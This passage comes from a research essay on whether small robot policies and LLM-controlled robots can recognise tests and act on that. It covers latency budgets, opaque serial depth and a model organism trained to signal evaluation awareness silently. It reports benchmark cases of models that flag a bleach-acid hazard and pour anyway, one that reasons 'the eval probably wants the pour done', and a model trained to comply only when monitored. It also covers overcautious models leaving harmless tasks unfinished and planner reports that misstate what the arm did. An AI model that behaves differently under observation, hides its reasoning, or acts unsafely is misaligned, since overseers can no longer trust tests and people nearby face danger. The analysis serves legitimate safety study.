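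A robot that can react slowly, such as an arm packing stationary jars on a bench, could use a larger backbone than one that must react quickly, such as a drone avoiding branches. At 20 actions a second, a chunk of 50 lasts 2.5 seconds. With ideal software, even the 16.7-billion-parameter version, which is twice the size of the largest small robot policy, would compute the next chunk in about half a second. But the arm would not respond to new images for up to 2.5 seconds. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* treats ten calls a second as the acceptable minimum, and even the 9.1-billion-parameter version falls short of that.

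If a latency deadline forced developers to use the original π0 instead of the 16.7-billion-parameter version, its language model would be about six times smaller. Li estimates that factual recall falls by 16 percentage points for each tenfold reduction in size, which suggests a loss of about 13 points here. The loss would probably affect obscure facts more than the general fact that developers test robots before release.

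One alternative to shrinking the model is to run it off the robot. By the same calculation, an 81-billion-parameter version of π0 would run at 9.6 calls a second on a data-centre processor, and π0 itself would respond sooner even on a consumer graphics card reached over WiFi than on the robot's Jetson. This only helps robots with a reliable connection.

Better software can also reduce latency. Xu and colleagues cut a π0.5 call from 318 to 44 milliseconds without removing any parameters. Their last step stored some weights in 4 bits, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model's capacity for facts drops at 4 bits but not at 8. In GR00T N1.7, the 4-bit weights were all in the action head, which stores nothing learned from web text. In π0.5, they were in the feed-forward layers of the language model, which contain most of its weights. An 8-bit version of π0.5 took 48 milliseconds, so developers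 could avoid the risk of losing facts with little added latency. Xu and colleagues checked how much compression changed the actions, which doesn't show whether it changed the facts stored in the model.

### How much could a robot write before it has to move?

Okcu and colleagues found that language models act more consistently on what they have worked out when they reason in writing first. A robot can do this without stopping only if it finishes writing while the arm is still carrying out the previous chunk of actions. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, models with about 3 to 5 billion parameters took 20 to 52 milliseconds per token on the Jetson. The table shows the most a model could write at those speeds.

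| Actions per chunk | Time at 20 actions a second | Tokens at 52 ms each | Tokens at 20 ms each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 s | 8 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 10 | 25 |
| 16 | 0.8 s | 15 | 40 |
| 50 | 2.5 s | 48 | 125 |

The real budget is smaller because the model also has to process the images and generate the actions. If these steps took as long as a whole π0.5 call, a chunk of 50 actions would leave time for about 40 to 105 tokens. Models that write out their reasoning also don't currently produce the longest chunks. Both of the benchmarked models that reason before acting produce chunks of 10.

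DeepThinkVLA takes 2.4 seconds to reason and produce half a second of movement, so an arm it controls would stand still almost 80% of the time. Without the reasoning, it takes 142 milliseconds. To keep the arm moving, DeepThinkVLA would have to cut its reasoning time by about 84%.

A robot would take between 0.3 and 0.9 seconds to write "The lamp is on, so someone is scoring this. Set the jars down slowly," which is about 17 tokens. That would fit within a chunk of 50, but within a chunk of 10 only at the fastest speeds. The robot could write down a conclusion about its oversight, but it would have no time to weigh one customer's interests against those of future customers, as the Kimi model did in the sales experiment.

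Smaller models can generate text faster. To produce each token, the computer has to read the model's weights from memory, and the Jetson reads at most 273 gigabytes a second. A model with 3 billion parameters stored in 16 bits takes up 6 gigabytes, so each token takes at least 22 milliseconds. With half a billion parameters, the minimum is about 4 milliseconds. In the same time, the smaller model could generate up to six times as much text, though it would store less knowledge.

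In *LiteVLA-H*, Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report even less time per additional token, 1.4 milliseconds, for a drone policy with 256 million parameters on another Jetson computer. At that speed, 2.5 seconds would allow over 1,700 tokens. But their timings don't fit a constant time per token. A one-sentence caption took 99 milliseconds longer than a single action token, equivalent to about 70 tokens at the reported speed. Two more sentences and an action cue added only 15 milliseconds, equivalent to about ten tokens. The 1.4 millisecond figure is therefore a poor basis for a token budget, but based on the measured totals, a very small model can write a few sentences in a fraction of a second.

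### What can a model work out without writing?

Most small policies produce no text, so any reasoning has to happen inside the network. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a limit on the length of such reasoning, called opaque serial depth. It is the longest run of step-by-step computation a model can do without passing through readable text.

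Counting the steps requires breaking the network down into simple operations on one or two numbers. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because four pairs become four sums, then two, then one. The depth is the length of the longest path through these operations, in the shallowest arrangement that computes the same result. Finding that arrangement is usually impractical, so the calculated depths are upper bounds.

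For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds are 4,490 steps with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 with 4 billion, 8,754 with 12 billion and 11,662 with 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. A formula by Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, helps to explain this:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

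L is the number of layers, d is the network's width, S is the number of input tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but doubling the width adds only four steps per layer. Much of a large model's extra size goes into width, which lets it store more but adds little to how long it can reason before it writes something. The two papers count steps under slightly different rules, so their totals can't be compared directly.

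A small backbone therefore loses much less silent reasoning than its parameter count suggests. SmolVLA is a partial exception because its developers removed half of the language model's layers.

Depth limits what a model can compute in a single pass, but the model may do much less than its depth allows. Computer scientists have reason to think that some planning problems can't be solved by any shallow network, so a model probably couldn't plan a long deception in one pass. Connecting a lamp to a score and the score to slow movements seems to take far fewer steps. But when Berglund and colleagues asked language models to combine two facts from training, the best one scored only 9%. The models may have had enough depth to combine the facts but not learned how.

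### Do denoising steps count as reasoning?

A flow-matching head runs several times before the arm moves, and each run starts from the result of the last. Neither paper on depth considers robot action heads, but the formula gives a rough estimate of how many steps this loop could add. For the π0 layer sizes listed in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, it gives about 3,100 steps for the vision encoder and language model together, and about 1,200 for one run of the action head. Ten runs could add up to 12,000 steps, nearly four times as many as processing the scene takes.

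This is an inference, and there are good reasons to doubt that the extra depth supports much reasoning about oversight. Only the half-finished action chunk passes from one run to the next. For a robot with two arms and 14 controlled joints, a chunk of 50 actions contains 700 numbers, and training pushes all of them towards a demonstrated movement. The head also receives the same backbone features on every run. The loop therefore seems much better suited to refining a movement than to inferring whether the robot is being observed.

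It is also unclear whether the half-finished chunk should count as opaque. Sheffield and colleagues treat half-finished images in an image generator as readable, because training ties them to pictures that people understand, but they treat the intermediate states of some text generators as opaque, because those are blends of numbers with no clear meaning. An engineer could plot a half-finished chunk and see roughly where the arm was heading. If that makes the chunk readable, the loop adds very little opaque depth.

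### Responding to a test without mentioning it

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides some evidence that a model can respond to a test without writing about it. A model organism is a model trained to have a property that researchers want to study. Here, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning.

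They first trained the model on about 164,000 generated documents describing a fictional family of models that behaved this way. Afterwards, the model used the sign, but it also wrote at length about whether it was being tested. A second round of training rewarded versions of its reasoning with those passages removed.

On MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions, the finished model used the sign in 99.7% of its answers, but its reasoning mentioned a test question only 17% of the time. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it used the sign in 5.0% of its answers. This rose to 94.3% when its instructions said it was being evaluated, though its reasoning still rarely mentioned evaluation. When its instructions said it wasn't being evaluated, it used the sign in at most 0.9% of answers on any of the 14 datasets reported. The model's use of the sign therefore depended on both the question's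 format and what it had been told about evaluation.

This makes it less likely that a model has to write "this is a test" before it can respond to one. But the model still wrote a reasoning trace, which could have carried relevant information in other words. The same model with its reasoning switched off would more closely match a robot policy. The researchers also taught the response directly, and using the sign didn't help the model achieve any goal, so the result is about acting on recognition rather than acting strategically.

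The behaviour also failed to carry over to tasks in which the model used tools. On two sets of such tasks, the model used the sign at most 6.3% of the time, even when it was told in its instructions that it was being evaluated. Controlling an arm is even further from the question-and-answer format in which the model learned the behaviour. The model also has 27 billion parameters, over three times as many as the largest small robot policy.

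Silent recognition was hard to detect from the network's activations. The researchers tried ten linear probes and two other methods of reading activations, all built on the original model, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear. Just before the reasoning began, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four datasets, where guessing gives 0.5. If a robot writes no reasoning for developers to read, they may not be able to rely on a probe instead.

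### Reasoning before the deadline

A model doesn't need to repeat reasoning if training has already stored the result. Sheffield and colleagues mention work on training language models to do several steps of a written chain of thought within a single pass. This makes better use of the network's existing depth without adding any.

DeepThinkVLA might be an example of the same thing in a robot. Each call became 17 times faster when Xu and colleagues made the model skip its reasoning, but they didn't check whether it still completed its tasks. If it did, training on written reasoning would have improved its actions in a way that no longer required the writing.

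For the jar-packing arm, a large model could reason at length about inspection lamps and scores, and developers could train the small policy to copy the movements the large model chose. The arm would then slow down under the lamp without delay. But it would behave more like Mimic than like Performer. It would probably still slow down after its backbone had learned that the lamp only meant maintenance, because a strategy stored this way can't easily adjust when the facts change.

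### A slow process beside a fast one

LiteVLA-H uses one small model at two speeds. Its fast mode produces a single action token in 51 milliseconds, enough for nearly 20 updates a second. Its slow mode can write three sentences about the scene and an action cue in 165 milliseconds. Williams and colleagues schedule one description for about every three actions and postpone it whenever an action is due. A separate flight controller keeps the drone stable.

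The descriptions are meant for logs and human operators, but developers could also feed them back into the fast mode, because the model's input has room for a short text about the mission. A sentence such as "an inspector is timing this flight" could then affect the next action, even though the model has no time to write such a sentence between two actions.

Other robots pair a large, slow planner with a small, fast policy. At 20 to 52 milliseconds per token, a planner that updates its command five times a second could generate at most 10 tokens per update. One that updates every ten seconds could generate about 190 to 500, which is enough to reason about whether a session might be a test. Planners on remote servers may generate tokens much faster.

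People can read a planner's conclusion if it reaches the arm as text, as in Hi Robot. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* analyses a two-speed design in which the fast action head takes the language model's internal activations as input instead. It estimates that this design would raise π0's rate on the Jetson from 19.0 to 27.8 action updates a second if the language model ran five times a second. But a conclusion about oversight could then influence the arm without appearing as text.

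### Remembering the answer

Whether a session is a test usually doesn't change from one second to the next. A robot could work it out once, before it starts moving, and act on the answer for the rest of the session. At 52 milliseconds per token, 300 tokens of reasoning take about 16 seconds, less than 3% of a ten-minute session. The budget of 8 to 125 tokens applies only to reasoning the robot must repeat for every chunk.

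To benefit from this, the robot needs memory between calls, and many current policies have none. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* describes π0 as memory-less because it predicts actions from the current observation alone. SmolVLA and most other VLAs have the same limitation. Such a policy has to recognise a test anew in every call from what the cameras show at that moment. MemER and VLRLA are exceptions because they were built to use a history.

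Adding memory would slow each call, but not prohibitively. The same calculation covers a version of π0 that keeps its processed images from earlier calls. On the Jetson, a call would take 53 milliseconds with no history, 123 milliseconds with 100 earlier sets of images and 768 milliseconds with 1,000. If the robot carried out all 50 actions after each call, 1,000 sets would cover about 42 minutes, and each call would still finish well within the 2.5 seconds available. Keeping a written conclusion would slow calls far less, since a short sentence takes up about a dozen tokens and each set of images takes up 768 tokens.

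One benchmarked model, MolmoAct2-Think, can already reuse some intermediate results. It normally generates tokens that describe the depth of the scene before it acts, but it can also reuse tokens from the previous frame, which cut a call on the Jetson from 4.2 to 1.5 seconds. These tokens describe distances, so they probably contain nothing about oversight, but they show that a robot can save time by keeping earlier results.

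Memory also changes how much a model can work out silently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a model's opaque serial depth has no fixed limit if it can store activations, process them further in a later call and store them again. A robot that makes two calls a second makes 1,200 in ten minutes, and each could continue where the last one stopped without missing its deadline. If the memory were ordinary text, the depth would stay the same as for one call, and developers could read what the robot had concluded.

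Suppose the inspection lamp flashed for one second, only at the start of each scored session. A jar-packing arm that has no memory and takes new images every 2.5 seconds might miss the flash. If it caught the flash, it could handle jars gently for one chunk of movements, but would then have no sign that it was being scored. An arm that saw the flash and could store a single line of text might handle every jar carefully until the session ended.

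## Do large models that control robots act on the suspicion that they are being tested?

Large general-purpose models can control robots, usually by issuing commands such as "pick up the bottle" that other software carries out. They can store far more facts about testing than a small policy can, and they can write hundreds of words before each command. If they still make little use of a suspicion that they are being tested, then size and latency can't be the only limits on whether a robot acts on what it knows.

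*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six large models that control robots on eleven tasks, each of which combines an ordinary instruction with a hazard in the scene that the instruction doesn't mention. In one, an operator asks for a buffer solution, but the two bottles on the run sheet contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which give off chlorine gas when mixed. In another, the robot has to clear away a knife, and the only free space is a child's toy box. The model can find the hazard in the sample records, on a label, in the layout of the scene or in what the robot has just done. The only safe response is to decline and tell a person.

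Alt ran every task in six settings, ranging from chat to robot control. The table gives the share of episodes in which the model carried out the hazardous action, either when first asked or after it declined and the operator insisted. The two middle columns combine Alt's counts for three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B), and three closed ones (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2).

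| Setting | What the model does | Open-weight | Closed | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, imagined robot | reads about a scene and says what a robot should do | 18% | 10% | 14% |
| Chat, as the robot | the same, but as the robot itself | 18% | 7% | 13% |
| Image | sees a picture instead of a description | 35% | 13% | 24% |
| Plan | writes a full list of commands from a text sensor log | 49% | 15% | 32% |
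| Closed loop, text | gives commands step by step and reads an updated log | 60% | 16% | 38% |
| Closed loop, simulator | does the same with a simulated arm and camera images | 83% | 8% | 47% |

The overall rise of 33 points (95% interval 22 to 43) appears in all eleven tasks but comes entirely from the open-weight models. DeepSeek went from 2% in chat to 80% in the simulator. Eleven tasks are too few to show reliably which step matters most. Telling the model that it is the robot made no measurable difference.

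### Acting despite the hazard

In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model flagged the hazard before it acted. DeepSeek, for example, noted that mixing the bleach and acid would produce chlorine, but decided to pour anyway and mention the danger in its report. In the two closed-loop settings, the share was 55%, and the model never mentioned the hazard in 32% of unsafe episodes. The share was lower there partly because the classifier had less text to read, but the model may also have failed to notice some hazards. DeepSeek refused to light a candle under a curtain in all 20 chat episodes but lit it in all ten simulator episodes. The reasoning that Alt quotes from one of those ten identifies only the lighter and the candle.

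Operators' insistence accounts for 41% of the unsafe episodes. Models that first declined later complied in 10% of cases in chat and 22% in the closed loop, mostly after one reassurance that contained no new information about the hazard. The two GPT models never complied in 1,131 such episodes, but they left 20% and 28% of harmless closed-loop tasks unfinished, compared with 9% to 12% for the other models. When Alt added a safe way to do the job, such as a clear strip of worktop for the knife, the six models used it in 55% of single-answer episodes and only 29% of closed-loop ones.

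Alt ran 11,480 episodes in all, including the harmless tasks and those with a safe alternative. The results show that large models often fail to act on what they know about a hazard, much as small policies often fail to act on an instruction they have encoded. Large models could also fail to act on the knowledge that a session is a test.

### How often the models suspected a test

Another language model read the written reasoning and marked episodes in which the model controlling the robot seemed to suspect a test. Among hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, it marked 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of closed-loop ones. A second classifier and a revised prompt gave similar rates. DeepSeek accounts for about two thirds of the marked episodes.

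| Setting | DeepSeek suspected a test, hazard present | DeepSeek suspected a test, no hazard | DeepSeek acted unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, imagined robot | 61% | 80% | 2% |
| Chat, as the robot | 43% | 52% | 1% |
| Image | 33% | 15% | 21% |
| Plan | 57% | 22% | 49% |
| Closed loop, text | 9% | 4% | 48% |
| Closed loop, simulator | 29% | 14% | 80% |

The models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the images are not photorealistic and a simulator might seem the most obvious sign of a test. Lack of time to think doesn't explain this, since DeepSeek wrote a median of about 2,000 words of reasoning per simulator episode, more than in any single-answer setting. At the speeds that Xu and colleagues measured on a robot's computer, generating that much text would take roughly one to two minutes.

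The benchmark's design kept suspicion down. In early versions, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two harmless jobs first. The software also didn't show a model its reasoning from the previous turn. A model that concluded "this is a test" while opening the fridge would have to work that out again before moving the bottle, unless it had put the conclusion in a message.

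### Does suspicion make a model safer?

DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test, but Alt judges that evaluation awareness does not appear to influence outcomes systematically. DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, compared with 25% and 38% for Kimi K3 and 57% and 63% for Qwen3.8-27B. Alt points out that if this pattern holds more generally, tests in simulation will make robots look safer than they are in deployment.

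The second judgement fits the data better. DeepSeek suspected a test most often in chat, where it was almost always safe anyway, so its suspicious episodes would look safer even if suspicion had no effect. To see by how much, suppose that within each setting s it acted unsafely at the same rate uₛ with or without suspicion. If nₛ is the number of suspicious episodes in that setting, the expected unsafe share among them is

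E = Σₛ nₛuₛ / Σₛ nₛ

| Model | Unsafe if suspicious: expected | Observed | Unsafe if not suspicious: expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28% | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 25% | 37% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 57% | 63% | 63% |

The mix of settings therefore accounts for well over half of the gap for DeepSeek and Kimi K3, and all of it for Qwen. DeepSeek's 255 suspicious episodes still include about nine fewer unsafe ones than expected, and Kimi's 85 include about four fewer. Differences between tasks could easily produce these shortfalls. Alt's tables don't show which tasks made the models suspicious, but the episodes are public, so someone could check.

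Even a real difference within one task wouldn't show that suspicion made the model safer, because noticing the hazard could cause both the suspicion and the refusal. Outside chat, DeepSeek suspected a test about twice as often when a hazard was present. A model that notices bleach next to acid has a reason to refuse and a reason to wonder whether someone put them there as a test.

Suspicion also can't explain why DeepSeek was so much safer in chat than in the simulator, because the difference remains in episodes where it stated no suspicion. Only two episodes in the first chat setting were unsafe, so at most two of the 43 without stated suspicion were (5%). In the simulator, at least 56 of the 78 episodes without stated suspicion were unsafe (72%).

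### Guessing what the test rewards

Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. In one buffer episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then noted that the operator's instruction was explicit, wrote "But the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured.

In this episode, the model recognised the test and considered what it rewards. If the model acted for that reason, it used a belief about oversight strategically, and doing so made it less safe. It may instead have acted because of the operator's instruction, since it cites both. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, a 2026 paper on language models, makes a related claim in its subtitle, "Capabilities Framing Predicts Compliance". A model that thinks its skill is being tested has a reason to finish the job, while one that thinks its safety is being tested has a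 reason to refuse. If both happen about equally often, the average effect of suspicion will be near zero even though it affects behaviour every time.

An experiment on belief sensitivity could settle this. The models in SayDo already receive a page of lab procedures. A researcher could add a line saying that reviewers score recordings from this bench for safety, that they score completed jobs, or that nobody reviews the recordings, and keep everything else the same. The lab's manager would need to have said that they want the opposite of what the reviewers reward, as in the contrastive method of Højmark and colleagues.

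SayDo does not vary whether a model believes it is being watched, so its evidence on suspicion is only correlational. Its sole author, Alt, set every model to low reasoning effort and tested no small VLA. Among the closed models, Claude Fable 5.2 returns only summaries of its reasoning, and the GPT models seldom return any. None of Claude's summaries from the hazardous tasks mentions a test. The closed models were the safest of the six, but they could have recognised the tests silently, as the model trained to do so with its section sign did.

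Mitrani Hadida and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to comply with a policy almost only when monitored, so the model can evidently use information about oversight. In SayDo, the same model without that training suspected a test in 8% of hazardous episodes, and it behaved about as expected in those episodes.

### Simulated and real robots

If models behaved better in a simulator because it looked like a test, they should refuse harmful instructions more often there than on a real robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google five dangerous jobs, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. Six of the models were tested both in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. When they controlled the position of the gripper, they refused 19% of the time in simulation and 18% on the robot. Three of them also controlled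 the joints directly, and refused 31% of the time in simulation and 41% on the robot.

Neither comparison suggests that the models behave better in simulation. But a real table set with a knife, a loaf and a baby doll may look just as much like a test, so the result doesn't show that the models were unaware of being tested or indifferent to it. Sun and colleagues assume, without having measured it, that evaluation awareness would raise refusal, and warn that their measured refusal rates may therefore be higher than those in ordinary use.

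They also found that every model refused less often when it controlled a robot than when it answered in text, whereas Alt's closed models showed no measurable change. Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but they used different tasks, prompts and scoring, so it isn't clear why their results differ. Given that difference, Alt's closed models can't be treated as representative of closed models in general.

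### Choosing an action and carrying it out

*Labference* (2026) compares large and small models on a task that separates choosing a weight from carrying out the choice. A balance already holds an unknown sample, and the robot has to reach a target reading by adding one of four weights (10, 20, 50 or 100 grams). If the balance reads 170 grams and the target is 180, the right choice is the 10-gram weight.

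| System | Trials | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 20% | 16% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 50 | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-driven control | 10 | 100% | 80% |

Picking a weight at random would be right 25% of the time, so the two small policies show no sign of using the reading, even after training on 180 demonstrations of the task. In the example above, π0.5 moved the 100-gram weight and GR00T N1.5 moved the 50-gram one. Both could grasp and place a weight but not choose the right one. The GPT-driven system chose correctly every time but sometimes dropped the weight. It needed about 30 minutes of computation per trial for about 50 seconds of movement, and the simulation paused while it computed.

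The trials weren't matched, and ten is a small number, but the difference in choice is too large to be chance. This difference is relevant to testing because recognising an inspection and deciding how to respond also requires choosing based on evidence in the scene. *Labference* plans to compare the choices a system states with those it carries out, and to test an agent that directs a small VLA, but it has no results for either yet.

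### What a small policy adds to a large planner

In SayDo's simulated robot, the large model chose commands such as "pour", and conventional motion-planning software moved the arm. That software contains no information about testing, so suspicion could affect what the robot did only through the large model's commands. If a small VLA replaced the software, the large model would still contain most of the knowledge and make most of the decisions, while the VLA would affect how fully the arm carried out those decisions.

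Suppose a planner directs the jar-packing arm and orders slow placement in 90% of scored sessions and 30% of unscored ones. The flip in its commands is 0.60. The arm doesn't obey perfectly. It sets a jar down slowly 80% of the time when told to and 20% of the time when not, whether or not anyone is scoring. The flip in its movements is then

F_arm = F_planner × (g₁ − g₀) = 0.60 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.36

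where g₁ and g₀ are the rates of slow placement with and without the order. If the arm ignored the planner, as π0.5 mostly ignored a changed instruction in a familiar scene, g₁ and g₀ would be equal and the flip would vanish from its movements. The planner would still be treating scored sessions differently, and a more obedient arm would later make this visible.

The small policy can also behave differently in scored and unscored sessions on its own, as Mimic did. Its movements would then differ while the planner's commands stayed the same. Developers who record both the commands and the movements can tell whether the planner or the small policy caused the difference, provided that the planner passes its commands as text.

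The planner's later reports are less reliable. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, warns of robots whose language module reports following the instructions while the physical policy does something else, and it classes this as deception. In a two-level robot, the same mismatch can arise without deception, because a planner that ordered a gentle placement may report one without checking what the arm did. The mismatch would be evidence of deception only if the planner had information that the jar had landed hard and reported otherwise.
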